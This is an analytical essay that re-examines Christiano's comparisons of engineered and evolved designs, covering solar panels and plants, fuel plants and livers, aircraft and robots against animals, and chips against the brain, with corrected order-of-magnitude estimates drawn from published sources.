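No version of the score counts the image processing done in the retina, where layers of nerve cells pick out edges and movement before the image reaches the brain. Skorka and Joseph's measures cover only image quality and power use. A camera that did the same processing would need extra computation, which would widen the gap between its power use and the eye's.

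Cameras also improved at very different rates depending on the measure. Christiano noted that a one-megapixel camera cost $10,000 in 1991, while a ten-megapixel phone camera cost about $15 when he wrote. The price per pixel had fallen by nearly 4 OOM, but he thought raw performance had risen by only 1 or 2 OOM. If the first AGI resembles the first digital cameras, it may lag the brain much more on cost than on performance.

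## Leaves and livers against solar panels and fuel plants

A solar panel converts roughly ten times as much of the sunlight it receives as a crop does. But a panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it, while the fastest-growing plants take a day or two. Christiano's table lists solar panels as 1 OOM better than plants on the first comparison and 4 OOM worse on the second. The table is right about which is better in each case, but the second gap is about 2.5 OOM according to published measurements.

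### How much sunlight each one converts

Yin and Struik (2015), in *Constraints to the potential efficiency of converting solar radiation into phytoenergy*, worked out step by step where crops lose energy. About half the energy in sunlight comes at wavelengths that plants can't use, and a healthy leaf absorbs 90% of the rest. The leaf needs at least eight photons, or particles of light, to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar, and the sugar holds only about 27% of the energy in those photons. The best possible efficiency is therefore:

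0.5 × 0.9 × 0.27 = 12%

Real crops do much worse. In wheat, rice and most other crops, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide often binds oxygen instead, which wastes about 35% of the remaining energy at 25°C. Maize and sorghum avoid nearly all of this loss by concentrating carbon dioxide around the enzyme, which also takes energy. In bright sunlight, leaves absorb more than they can process and release the surplus as heat. Fields are also partly bare early and late in the season. Yin and Struik estimate that well-managed crops convert about 2.2% of the sunlight that falls on a field, or 3.0% for crops like maize. A typical crop converts 1% or less over a full season.

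Other researchers give similar figures. *Coordination of carbon assimilation, allocation, and utilization*, a review of cereal yields, puts the theoretical maximum efficiency of converting sunlight into biomass at about 4.6% for most crops and 6% for crops like maize, and says real crops reach half of that or less. *Photosynthetic energy conversion efficiency* (Slattery and Ort, 2015), an analysis of 164 published studies, also cites estimates of less than half the maximum.

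Commercial silicon panels now convert just under 25% of sunlight, up from about 17% ten years ago, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a survey from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. The best silicon cell in a laboratory reaches 27.9%, and cells that work under concentrated sunlight reach 47.6%. Outdoors, installed systems typically deliver 80 to 90% of what their rating implies, according to the previous year's edition (Fraunhofer ISE, 2025), which brings a 25% panel down to 20–22%. That is 7 to 10 times as much as a well-managed crop converts and at least 20 times as much as a typical one, an advantage of about 0.8 to 1.3 OOM for engineers.

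This comparison favours the panel because a plant's output is already stored, while electricity is lost unless it is used or stored. *Comparing photosynthetic and photovoltaic efficiencies and recognizing the potential for improvement* therefore compares plants with panels whose electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, so that both make fuel. USDA ARS, the research agency of the US Department of Agriculture, gives the resulting annual efficiencies as about 10% for the panel and 1% for crops, which is still a gap of one order of magnitude. The gap is smaller for the best plants. WashU's *Turning plants into power houses* mentions crop yields of 2 to 4%, and over short periods in ideal conditions photosynthesis comes within a factor of two or three of the panel.

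One participant in a LessWrong exchange, *Do you have a source in mind for photosynthesis efficiency?*, argued that there may be hardly any gap between plants and solar panels. He counted a plant's output before it makes sugar, when it has made only ATP and NADPH, the molecules that power its cells. He gave a maximum efficiency of 28% at that point, which would roughly equal a commercial panel. But Yin and Struik attribute most of the loss within photosynthesis to making these two molecules, and much less to turning them into sugar. If they are right, the maximum should be closer to their 12% for sugar than to 28%. The comparison would also be between a theoretical limit for plants and the efficiency of panels people can actually buy.

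Conversion efficiency also leaves out some of the work plants do. The Scientific American article Christiano linked for this comparison points out that plants take carbon dioxide directly from the air, where it is very dilute, and make fuel from it. A system that only splits water doesn't have to do this.

### How long each one takes to repay its energy

Christiano estimated a panel's payback period from its price. Large solar installations cost about $1 per watt of capacity when he wrote, and at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours:

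20,000 watt-hours ÷ 1 watt = 20,000 hours

With five hours of full sun a day, that takes 4,000 days, or about 11 years. He compared this with water plants that double in about half a day. The ratio is 8,000, or 3.9 OOM.

Researchers can also add up the energy that factories use to make a solar power system, instead of estimating it from the system's price. Fraunhofer ISE gives an energy payback period of 0.9 to 1.1 years for systems made in Europe, depending on how sunny the location is, and 1.0 to 1.3 years for rooftop systems made in China. Philipps and Warmuth also give about a year. This is roughly a tenth of Christiano's figure, mainly because energy accounts for only a small part of a solar power system's price.

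His doubling time of half a day for plants is too short. The fastest-growing known flowering plant as of 2015 was *Wolffia microscopica*, a tiny floating plant in the duckweed family, which doubled in 29.3 hours in the laboratory. *Comparative Transcriptomic and Physiological Profiling Reveals Species-Associated Differences Across Five Duckweed Species* gives 24 to 48 hours for duckweeds in ideal conditions. *Duckweed Is a Promising Feedstock of Biofuels* gives 16 to 24 hours.

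Most duckweeds grow more slowly than this. *Growth Variation Among Thai Duckweed Species Under Axenic Conditions*, which compared four species, reports doubling times from about 4 days to 28. Depending on which panel figure one pairs with which plant, the gap could be anything from 1 to 4 OOM:

| Panel's payback period | Plant's doubling time | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 days, from its price | Half a day, Christiano's figure | 3.9 OOM |
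| 4,000 days, from its price | 29.3 hours, fastest *Wolffia* | 3.5 OOM |
| 1 year, from energy used | Half a day, Christiano's figure | 2.9 OOM |
| 1 year, from energy used | 29.3 hours, fastest *Wolffia* | 2.5 OOM |
| 1 year, from energy used | 4.2 days, fastest Thai duckweed | 1.9 OOM |
| 1 year, from energy used | 28 days, slowest Thai duckweed | 1.1 OOM |

The fourth row is closest to Christiano's intended comparison, since it keeps his choice of the fastest plant but uses measurements for both sides. It still needs two adjustments, one that lowers the gap and one that raises it. First, a doubling time is a little shorter than a payback period, because new tissue starts collecting light before the plant has finished doubling. For steady exponential growth, the payback period is the doubling time divided by 0.69, or about 42 hours for *Wolffia*. This lowers the gap to 2.3 OOM.

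The other adjustment removes a credit for saved fuel. Fraunhofer ISE credits a panel with the fuel that power stations would have burned to make the same electricity. It assumes they convert 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour from the panel counts as nearly three. Without this credit, the payback period would be about three years instead of one, and the gap would grow by 0.5 OOM. The credit is reasonable if the electricity replaces power from burning fuel, but less so if the purpose is to make fuel, as a plant does. With both adjustments, the gap is 2.8 OOM, so 2.5 is a fair middle figure.

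In the laboratory, the plants also benefit from a nutrient solution and plenty of room. In a crowded pond they shade each other and can't keep doubling. *Flowering and Seed Production across the Lemnaceae* reports duckweed yields of 13 to 38 dry tonnes per hectare a year, compared with 6 to 9 for maize. At about 4 kilocalories per gram, even 38 tonnes contains only about 1% of the solar energy that a fairly sunny hectare receives in a year. Duckweed quickly recovers the energy used to build it because that amount is so small, even though it converts sunlight no better than an ordinary crop.

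### What a leaf costs to build

Christiano also compared the energy needed to build 10 square metres of solar panel with that needed to build the same area of leaf, and found a gap of about six orders of magnitude. His calculations contain two slips involving area and mass.

He took a standard panel, which has 60 cells that are each 156 millimetres square, to cover about 10 square metres. The cells actually cover about 1.5:

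60 × 0.156 m × 0.156 m = 1.46 m²

The panel weighs about 40 pounds, or 18 kilograms, so each square metre weighs about 12 kilograms. Fraunhofer ISE gives 11.6 kilograms. Christiano took rice leaves to weigh 20 to 50 grams per square metre and concluded that leaves were about 50 times lighter than panels. With the correct area, leaves are 230 to 580 times lighter.

This slip didn't affect his estimate of build cost. There he assumed that 10 square metres of panel produce 2 kilowatts (about right) and cost $2,000, enough to buy 40,000 kilowatt-hours. But he wrongly took the same area of leaves to weigh 40 grams. At 20 to 50 grams per square metre, it weighs 200 to 500 grams.

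He also assumed that leaves contain 0.2 kilocalories per gram, as fresh spinach does. Spinach is mostly water, but botanists usually dry a leaf before measuring its mass per square metre. Yin and Struik's figure for the energy in sugar is equivalent to about 4 kilocalories per gram of dry matter. On that basis, the leaves contain 800 to 2,000 kilocalories, or 0.9 to 2.3 kilowatt-hours, instead of Christiano's 0.01. The gap falls to between 4.2 and 4.6 OOM. If the 20 to 50 grams included water, the gap would be 5.5 to 5.9 OOM.

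The dry figure fits better with how fast plants grow. Ten square metres of leaf in full sun for five hours a day receive about 50 kilowatt-hours. A well-managed crop converts 2.2% of that, or 1.1 kilowatt-hours a day, so the leaves would recover the energy used to make them in one to two days, about as fast as *Wolffia*. On the fresh figure they would take one to two and a half hours, far faster than any known flowering plant. The correction also explains why Christiano's own figures implied a recovery time of about a minute.

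The gap is even smaller when measured by the energy used to build the panel instead of its price. If the panel generates that much energy in a year, building it took about 3,650 kilowatt-hours, assuming 2 kilowatts of capacity and five hours of sun a day. That is 3.2 to 3.6 OOM more than the energy the leaves contain.

The energy needed to build a device equals its payback period multiplied by the energy it captures each day. A panel captures about 1 OOM more energy than a leaf and takes about 2.5 OOM longer to pay back, so it needs about 3.5 OOM more energy to build. The same two technologies can therefore lead a forecaster to expect that engineers will outdo the brain or fall far short of it, depending on whether the forecaster looks only at conversion or only at payback.

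Part of the difference in build energy comes from how long a leaf and a panel have to last. Glass and the aluminium frame make up about 80% of a panel's mass, while the silicon that converts light makes up less than 3%. The glass and frame help protect the cells for 20 years or more, in which time the panel returns about 20 times the energy used to make it. A leaf that recovered its build energy in two days and lasted 40 days would return the same multiple. Leaves therefore recover their build energy faster partly because they are made of short-lived parts that take little energy to build. Engineers would probably build much lighter panels if they wanted to replace them every season.

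### Fat and liquefied gas

Christiano also compares the payback of a liver making fat with that of industrial plants making liquefied gas. A power-to-gas plant uses electricity to split water, then combines the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane, the main component of natural gas. A second plant cools the methane into a liquid, which makes it compact enough to store for a long time.

Christiano put the cost of a power-to-gas plant at $800 per kilowatt of capacity. That buys about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, so the plant has to run for 15,000 hours to store that much energy. A liquefaction plant costs about $500 for each tonne it can process in a year. The $500 buys 10,000 kilowatt-hours and a tonne of gas contains 15,000, so the plant takes about eight months, or 6,000 hours, to liquefy gas containing as much energy as its cost would buy. The two times add up to about 20,000 hours.

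A 1.5-kilogram liver contains about 2,250 kilocalories, which Christiano rounded up to 2,500 to allow for the energy used in making it. He assumed that a person can store at most 1,000 kilocalories a day as fat, and that doing so uses a fifth of the liver's machinery. A liver that did nothing else could then store 5,000 kilocalories a day, repaying the 2,500 in 12 hours. The gap between livers and fuel plants is about 3.2 orders of magnitude.

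Christiano called the one-fifth share a "wild guess", and it makes a large difference. If we count the whole liver and use the 1,000 kilocalories it stores, it takes 60 hours to store as much energy as went into making it, and the gap falls to 2.5 OOM. This understates the liver's efficiency, because the liver does many other things, but it avoids guessing how much of the organ makes fat.

The figure for the gas plants also comes entirely from their prices. For solar panels, this method gave a payback period about ten times the published measurements. If it overstates the payback period of gas plants by as much, the gap is only about 1.5 to 2.2 OOM. But Christiano assumed that the plants run day and night. If they ran only on solar power, for five hours a day, their payback period would be 11 years and the gap would grow by 0.7 OOM.

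As with solar panels, engineering compares better with nature on conversion efficiency than on payback. Christiano estimated that factories can turn electricity into chemical energy at about 40% efficiency. If the electricity comes from a 25% efficient solar panel, about 10% of the energy in sunlight ends up as fuel, compared with 1 to 3% for crops. He had no figure for how efficiently the liver turns sugar into fat, so its conversion efficiency can't be compared directly with that of gas plants.

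### What falling prices do to the gap

Solar power has become much cheaper since Christiano wrote. Fraunhofer ISE gives an average cost of €617 per kilowatt for large installations in 2023, or roughly $0.67 per watt. At his electricity price, this reduces the payback period from 20,000 hours to about 13,000. The panels cost $0.13 per watt in 2024, and the rest of the installed cost goes on things like wiring, supports and labour. Counting the panels alone gives a payback period of 2,600 hours, or 520 days of sun, which isn't far from the published figure of a year.

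The gap in money has also been closing faster than the gap in energy. Each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled, their price has fallen by about 26% and their energy payback period by about 13%. Each doubling therefore narrows the price gap by about 0.13 OOM, but the energy gap by only about 0.06 OOM. Most of the progress in price comes from making panels more cheaply in ways other than saving energy, such as building larger factories.

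The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the date of the comparison. Christiano thought solar panels became practical in the 1960s, when they cost about 100 times as much as when he wrote. By his method, those panels would have been 6 OOM worse than the fastest water plants on payback, compared with 4 OOM for the panels of his own time.

Cheaper panels also make electricity cheaper, which has the opposite effect, because cheaper electricity raises the energy estimate for every device under Christiano's method. Fraunhofer ISE puts the average cost of power from large solar installations at €0.036 per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Dividing €617 by that figure gives about 17,000 hours, slightly less than Christiano's 20,000. Most of the cost of solar power comes from building the installation, so panel and electricity prices tend to fall together and their ratio changes little.

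The gap grows for devices whose prices don't fall along with the price of electricity. If electricity dropped from $0.05 to $0.025 per kilowatt-hour and the gas plants still cost the same, their payback period would double to 40,000 hours. Christiano's method would then put them another 0.3 OOM behind the liver, even though their performance hadn't changed.

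## Muscles and wings against motors and aircraft

Christiano's table lists moving machines as two orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than animals, with no calculation behind the figure. This is too pessimistic for most machines. An airliner moves a kilogram at least as far per joule as a large seabird probably could without help from the wind, and legged robots use very roughly 3 to 8 times as much energy as animals of the same size. The gap is close to two orders of magnitude for the first aeroplane, but only if the wind helps the bird and the aeroplane flies against it.

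### Christiano's drone and robot arm

Christiano's notes on movement compare drones with flying insects, and an industrial robot arm with a human arm. The smallest drone he found was 40 millimetres across, and the smallest flying insect was 0.15 millimetres, about 300 times smaller. The robot arm, the UR5, weighs 20 kilograms without its power source, lifts 5 kilograms and uses 200 watts. A human arm weighs 4 kilograms, lifts 20 kilograms and is about 20% efficient.

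He wanted better measures but didn't say what was wrong with these. They leave out the energy a movement takes, and they make the size of the gap depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether to compare lengths or weights. The drone is 2.4 OOM longer than the insect, but if they had the same shape and density, it would be 7 OOM heavier.

The human arm can lift five times its own weight and the UR5 robot a quarter of its own, a gap of 1.3 OOM. But an industrial robot has to repeat its lift all day, which few people could do with 20 kilograms. The two may be about equally energy-efficient. If the UR5 raised its 5 kilograms at one metre a second, it would deliver 49 watts of useful power from 200 watts of electricity, an efficiency of about 25%.

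### Mass, distance and energy

A fair comparison between an albatross and an airliner has to allow for their difference in size. One measure that does so is transport efficiency:

transport efficiency = mass × distance ÷ energy

The unit is kg·m/J. A flyer that scores 0.5 moves one kilogram half a metre on one joule. Roboticists usually prefer the inverse, cost of transport, which *Refining Motion for Peak Performance* (2025) defines as energy divided by weight times distance:

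cost of transport = energy ÷ (mass × g × distance)

Here g is the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Cost of transport has no units, and lower is better. A transport efficiency of 0.5 kg·m/J corresponds to a cost of transport of about 0.2.

Energy per distance is a force, so for a flyer these measures depend on how hard it must push against the air. The physicist David MacKay, in a chapter on planes that Life Itself hosts, gives the force as the sum of two terms:

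force = ½cρAv² + ½(mg)² ÷ (ρv²S)

The first term is ordinary drag, which rises with speed v. It also depends on the density of the air ρ, the plane's frontal area A and a number c for how streamlined it is. The second is the force that comes with staying up. It falls with speed, and S is the cross-section of the air that the wings push down. The sum is smallest at the speed where the two terms are equal:

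smallest force = mg × √(cA ÷ S)

At that speed, drag is a fixed fraction of the flyer's weight, and the fraction depends on the flyer's shape. Dividing it by the efficiency of the engine or muscle gives the cost of transport. For example, if a Boeing 747's drag is an eighteenth of its weight and its engines turn a third of the fuel's energy into thrust, its cost of transport is 0.17, which means each joule of fuel moves 0.6 kg one metre.

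### AI Impacts' flyers

AI Impacts planned to ask five questions about each of its 32 design problems: how efficient the first machines to match nature were; how long engineers took to reach half, equal and double nature's performance; what their progress looked like around the point of equality; how long they then needed to find a more efficient design; and how closely the first equal design resembled nature's.

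For flight, AI Impacts (2020) chose its examples informally. It started with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, whose transport efficiencies were surprisingly similar. It then looked for machines built to save energy, such as the Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered plane that crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model plane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. Each flyer has a low estimate based on the most pessimistic inputs and a high estimate based on the most optimistic ones. The last column below compares the middle estimates.

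| Flyer | Date | Transport efficiency (kg·m/J) | Gap to the albatross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 0.022–0.061 | 1.7 OOM |
| Wright Model B | 1910 | 0.036–0.12 | 1.5 OOM |
| Vickers Vimy, a bomber | 1917 | 0.081–0.25 | 1.1 OOM |
| P-51 Mustang, a fighter | 1940 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.8 OOM |
| Gossamer Albatross | 1979 | 0.19–0.46 | 0.8 OOM |
| Airbus A320 | 1980s | 0.33–0.61 | 0.7 OOM |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1980s | 0.39–0.83 | 0.6 OOM |
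| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 2003 | 0.086–0.16 | 1.3 OOM |
| Monarch butterfly | – | 0.065–0.36 | 1.0 OOM |
| Wandering albatross | – | 1.4–3.0 | – |

*Flights of wonder*, a post published with the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won". On these figures, the albatross is 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine. The ranges for the 747 and the albatross reflect only uncertainty about their weight. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400*, used the same fuel consumption, 10.77 kilograms per kilometre, for an empty plane and for one at its maximum take-off weight of 397 tonnes. A full plane burns more fuel than an empty one, so the true range for the 747's efficiency is probably narrower.

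AI Impacts also compared how far each flyer gets on a given amount of energy, regardless of its weight. The monarch goes 3,000 to 20,000 times as far as the model plane, the best of the original machines. A monarch can fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. But it weighs 0.6 grams and the model plane weighs several kilograms, so most of the monarch's advantage comes from being light.

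### Help from the wind

The albatross's muscles alone can't explain its score. Fernandez (2020) combined an average ground speed of 12 metres a second with an energy use of about 50 watts, only 2.35 times the bird's resting rate. The middle estimate of 2.2 kg·m/J is equivalent to a cost of transport of 0.046. An albatross glides about 20 metres for every metre it sinks, so its drag is about a twentieth of its weight, and in still air its cost of transport would be at least 0.05 even with perfectly efficient muscles. With muscles that are 20% efficient, it would be 0.25, or about 0.4 kg·m/J, which is near the bottom of the 747's range.

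The wind provides the rest of the energy. Albatrosses save energy by repeatedly climbing against the wind, then turning and descending with it, according to a 2022 *SIAM News* article from the University of Cincinnati. They gain energy from the difference in speed between the slow air near the waves and the faster air above.

Monarchs also depend on moving air. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that they soar for 50 to 85% of the time, and describes its figures as very rough. Two studies described in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99* found that a monarch uses 24 to 31 times as much energy flapping as gliding. AI Impacts estimates that a monarch flies 99 to 143 metres per joule under its own power. Multiplying by its mass gives 0.06 to 0.09 kg·m/J, about the same as the Wright Model B.

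Whether to count energy from the wind depends on the purpose of the comparison. Finding that energy is part of how an albatross solves the real problem of crossing an ocean on very little food. But machines can use the wind too. DroneXL (2025) describes a project called Albatross, with funding from the American defence research agency DARPA, that aims to teach drones to soar like seabirds. If it works, engineers will be able to count the wind's energy in a drone's favour too, without having built a better wing or motor.

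### The solar plane that seemed to win

In 2022 a calculation error led AI Impacts to reverse its verdict and conclude that engineers beat evolution on this measure. It had added the Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar-powered plane, and mistakenly credited it with 111.7 kg·m/J, nearly 2 orders of magnitude better than the albatross.

AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the length of a 56,000-kilometre flight by the energy in the plane's 24 kilograms of batteries. The batteries hold about 37,600 kilojoules, which gives 1,490 metres per kilojoule. But the batteries hold that much energy on a single charge, and the plane recharges them from sunlight every day. The page gives the flight's duration as 26 days, while the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) gives 64.

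If the Zephyr used one full charge each night for 64 nights, it flew about 23 metres per kilojoule. At 75 kilograms, that is 1.7 kg·m/J, within the albatross's range. This leaves out the energy the motors draw directly from the solar panels by day. If they use as much energy by day as at night, the figure falls to about 0.9 kg·m/J, slightly above the best estimate for the 747. The plane's ability to fly for months without refuelling is better evidence of good panels and batteries than of low energy use per kilometre.

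### How the gap changed after 1903

The wind also distorts the figure for the first aeroplane, the Wright Flyer. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) uses a ground speed of 4.4 metres a second, from a flight of 852 feet in 59 seconds. The plane was flying into a headwind of more than 20 miles an hour, or 9 metres a second, so it moved through the air about three times as fast as over the ground. Calculated from airspeed, its efficiency was about 0.07 to 0.19 kg·m/J. That is at least as good as the efficiency of the 1910 Model B, which *Energy efficiency of Wright model B* (Fernandez, 2020) calculates from the normal cruising speed. The headwind therefore probably explains the improvement from the Flyer to the Model B in the table.

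An albatross in still air would score about 0.4, so the first aeroplane was only 0.3 to 0.8 OOM behind it. The table's gap of 1.7 OOM comes largely from comparing a bird helped by the wind with a plane flying into a headwind.

These dates roughly answer the first of AI Impacts' questions, though a handful of aircraft can't show exactly when engineers passed each point. The Vimy came close to the monarch's middle estimate of 0.21 within 14 years of the first flight. The Mustang nearly doubled it by 1940 and roughly matched the albatross in still air. By then aeroplanes had been carrying mail and passengers for over 20 years, without having to match birds first. No fuel-burning plane in the collection has matched an albatross helped by the wind.

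*Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft, 1960 to 2008* reports that the fuel efficiency of new jets, per tonne carried one kilometre, improved by 3.6% a year in the 1960s but only 0.3% a year after 2000. Compounded over the whole period, the gains roughly double efficiency, an improvement of 0.3 orders of magnitude. *Trends in Fuel Efficiency, Selected Passenger Jet Planes*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, attributes about 70% of the improvement in airliners to engines and 25% to aerodynamics.

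Physics probably explains much of the slowdown. An engine that already turns a third of its fuel's energy into thrust can improve by at most a factor of three. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) reports that all its flyers fell within two orders of magnitude on transport efficiency, and suggests that this range may be natural "for some reason". MacKay's equation provides a reason, because in it transport efficiency depends only on the flyer's shape and the efficiency of its engine or muscles, not on its size. Flight may therefore be a poor guide to problems where engineers start much further from the physical limit.

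### What birds and insects still do better

Animals keep a clear lead at small sizes. A monarch can migrate 3,000 kilometres, which even the best drones cannot do, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications*. AI Impacts wanted to include microdrones but found no data on them. Small engines seem to be a problem, since the Spirit of Butts' Farm was built to save fuel a century after the Wright Flyer and still scores well below a 747.

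Birds and insects also hover, turn sharply and land on branches. AI Impacts says it didn't measure turning, hovering or landing, so its figures can't show how far birds and insects lead aircraft in these abilities.

Animals also have to build and repair themselves. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) pointed out that organisms assemble and reproduce themselves at ordinary temperatures, usually from materials and energy they collect themselves. A bird can regrow a worn feather, while an airliner needs mechanics and a supply of parts. These requirements limit the designs that evolution can use, ruling out a jet engine for example, although they don't affect transport efficiency itself.

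### Legs and wheels

On land, an animal's cost of transport depends heavily on its size. A standard rule in physiology, based on the extra energy that running takes, gives a cost of transport of about 1.1 for a one-kilogram animal, falling by about half for each tenfold increase in mass. It is about 1.8 for a 220-gram rat and 0.5 for a 15-kilogram dog. Comparing a small robot with a person or a horse therefore makes the robot seem less efficient than it is for its size.

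The robot closest in size to a rat is Q8bot, a four-legged machine that weighs about 220 grams. *Design of Q8bot* (2025) measured the electric current its motors drew and found a lowest cost of transport of 6.0, at 0.18 metres a second. That is 3.4 times the rat's, or 0.5 OOM worse. *MiNI-Q* (2026) found a lowest cost of transport of 7.1 for a similar miniature robot.

Larger robots have a lower cost of transport, but researchers often leave out part of the energy used. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a cost of transport of 0.77 to 0.92 for a robot that changes its gait to suit its speed, and 0.98 to 1.55 for robots that use a single gait. These figures count only the mechanical power at the joints, not the energy that motors lose as heat or the electricity that computers and sensors use.

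The omitted part can be large. In *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026), electronics that draw power even when the robot stands still accounted for about half the total. If the same is true of the robot that changes its gait, its cost of transport is at best about 1.5. If it weighs about 15 kilograms, as many four-legged robots do, that is three times a dog's, again 0.5 OOM worse. Counting the fuel burned to generate the electricity, at 40% efficiency, adds 0.4 OOM to both this gap and Q8bot's.

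A simulation study gives a similar figure. *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) copied the movements of 20 people in four tasks onto a simulated humanoid robot, and found that human muscles were on average 3.3 times as efficient as the motors that drive the robot's joints. The gap was largest for movements like jumping and squatting, where people use the springiness of their tendons. The simulations left out the forces between feet and ground, so this is only a rough check.

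Wheels avoid much of the work that legs do. *WaveForward* (2026) compared the same four-legged robot trotting and rolling on casters along the same route on a university campus. The mechanical cost of transport was 89% lower on casters, but total energy use fell by only 55%, from 91 watt-hours to 41. The size of the saving again depends on which of these researchers count.

Cars do better still. An electric car that weighs 1,800 kilograms and uses 160 watt-hours per kilometre has a cost of transport of about 0.03. The physiologists' rule predicts about 0.10 for an animal of that weight, so the car is 0.5 OOM better. The advantage shrinks to 0.1 OOM if we count the fuel used at the power station. The car also needs a road, while the animal can cross a hillside.

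### Why good motors haven't made good runners

Weak motors don't explain why robots lag behind animals at running. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) compared the two on five subsystems needed for running: power, frame, actuation, sensing and control. With few exceptions, the engineered subsystems matched or beat the biological ones. Animals were still far better at running, with more agility, range and robustness, and the researchers attributed this to how well the parts work together. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) likewise reports that robot actuators exceed muscle in power density and peak torque, yet robots run more slowly than animals.

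Recent work on integration has produced fairly modest energy savings. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid with gravity tilted by up to five degrees, as if it were walking downhill, and then gradually removed the tilt. On the physical robot, this reduced the energy needed to walk forward by 16% when training also used recordings of human movement. Without the recordings, the saving was 4.5%, too small to distinguish from the variation between trials. In *Learning Purposeful Co-designs*, optimising a robot's body for its task reduced the energy needed by 19% for inspection and 36% (0.2 OOM) for carrying a load.

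### Which machines are 2 OOM worse

On energy, almost none of these machines are. The Wright Flyer is as much as 2.1 OOM worse than the albatross if we take the best estimate for the bird and the worst for the plane, but that comparison depends on the wind. MiNI-Q is 1.7 OOM worse than a 500-kilogram horse, though most of that gap comes from the difference in size.

Christiano's single row would be more accurate split into three. Legged robots are about 0.5 to 1 OOM worse than animals of the same size. Large aircraft range from about 0.6 OOM worse than an albatross helped by the wind to slightly better than one without that help. Wheeled vehicles on roads are slightly better than animals. His figure might still be right for tiny flying machines, where data are scarce, or for abilities that cost of transport doesn't measure, such as agility.

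## The brain against computer chips

A server from 2025 uses about 20 times as much energy as a human brain for the same amount of computation, if the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. For the V100, the chip in Christiano's table, the factor was about 300 before he adjusted it. But estimates of the brain's FLOP/s span at least four orders of magnitude, so the server could use anywhere from a fifth as much energy as the brain to 2,000 times as much for the same computation.

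### Where the brain's figure comes from

Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s, because neurons don't perform floating-point operations. In his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Cotra drew on, Joe Carlsmith therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a bridge across the river, but a better design might need fewer.

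Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to imitate the signals between neurons, which send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across connections called synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second

In the simplest model, a spike adds one number, the synapse's strength, to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover learning and details such as how the spike's effect fades, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes a similar amount. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter summary, allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10^11 neurons.

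Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith used a much lower rate because firing takes energy. By one calculation he cites, neurons firing an average of 1.8 times a second would use more energy than the whole brain consumes.

He also based estimates on programs that can already imitate what parts of the brain do. Moravec had estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass or synapses, so the whole brain would need 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its signals need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which raises the estimate for the brain to between 10^16 and 10^20. Estimates for the brain based on image-recognition programs, which do some of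 the work of the visual cortex, range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

Physics puts a rough upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's work. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases eight bits, it could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. The limit isn't strict, because some computations erase very few bits, but several of the experts thought the brain's work would take far fewer FLOP/s than this.

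Carlsmith mentioned an estimate from AI Impacts based on how quickly information moves around the brain. Computers that move information that fast typically perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He hadn't checked the estimate and gave it little weight.

He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

### Why neuroscientists disagree

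Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith spoke to start from simple models that have had some success, and add detail only when evidence shows it is needed. Others start from the brain's full biological complexity and want proof before they leave anything out. Existing evidence can't show which approach is right. Researchers have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

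Small differences in method can change the estimate greatly. Carlsmith counted computation only when a spike arrives. If a simulation has to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, it needs at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One detailed neural-network model of a single neuron takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, which would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

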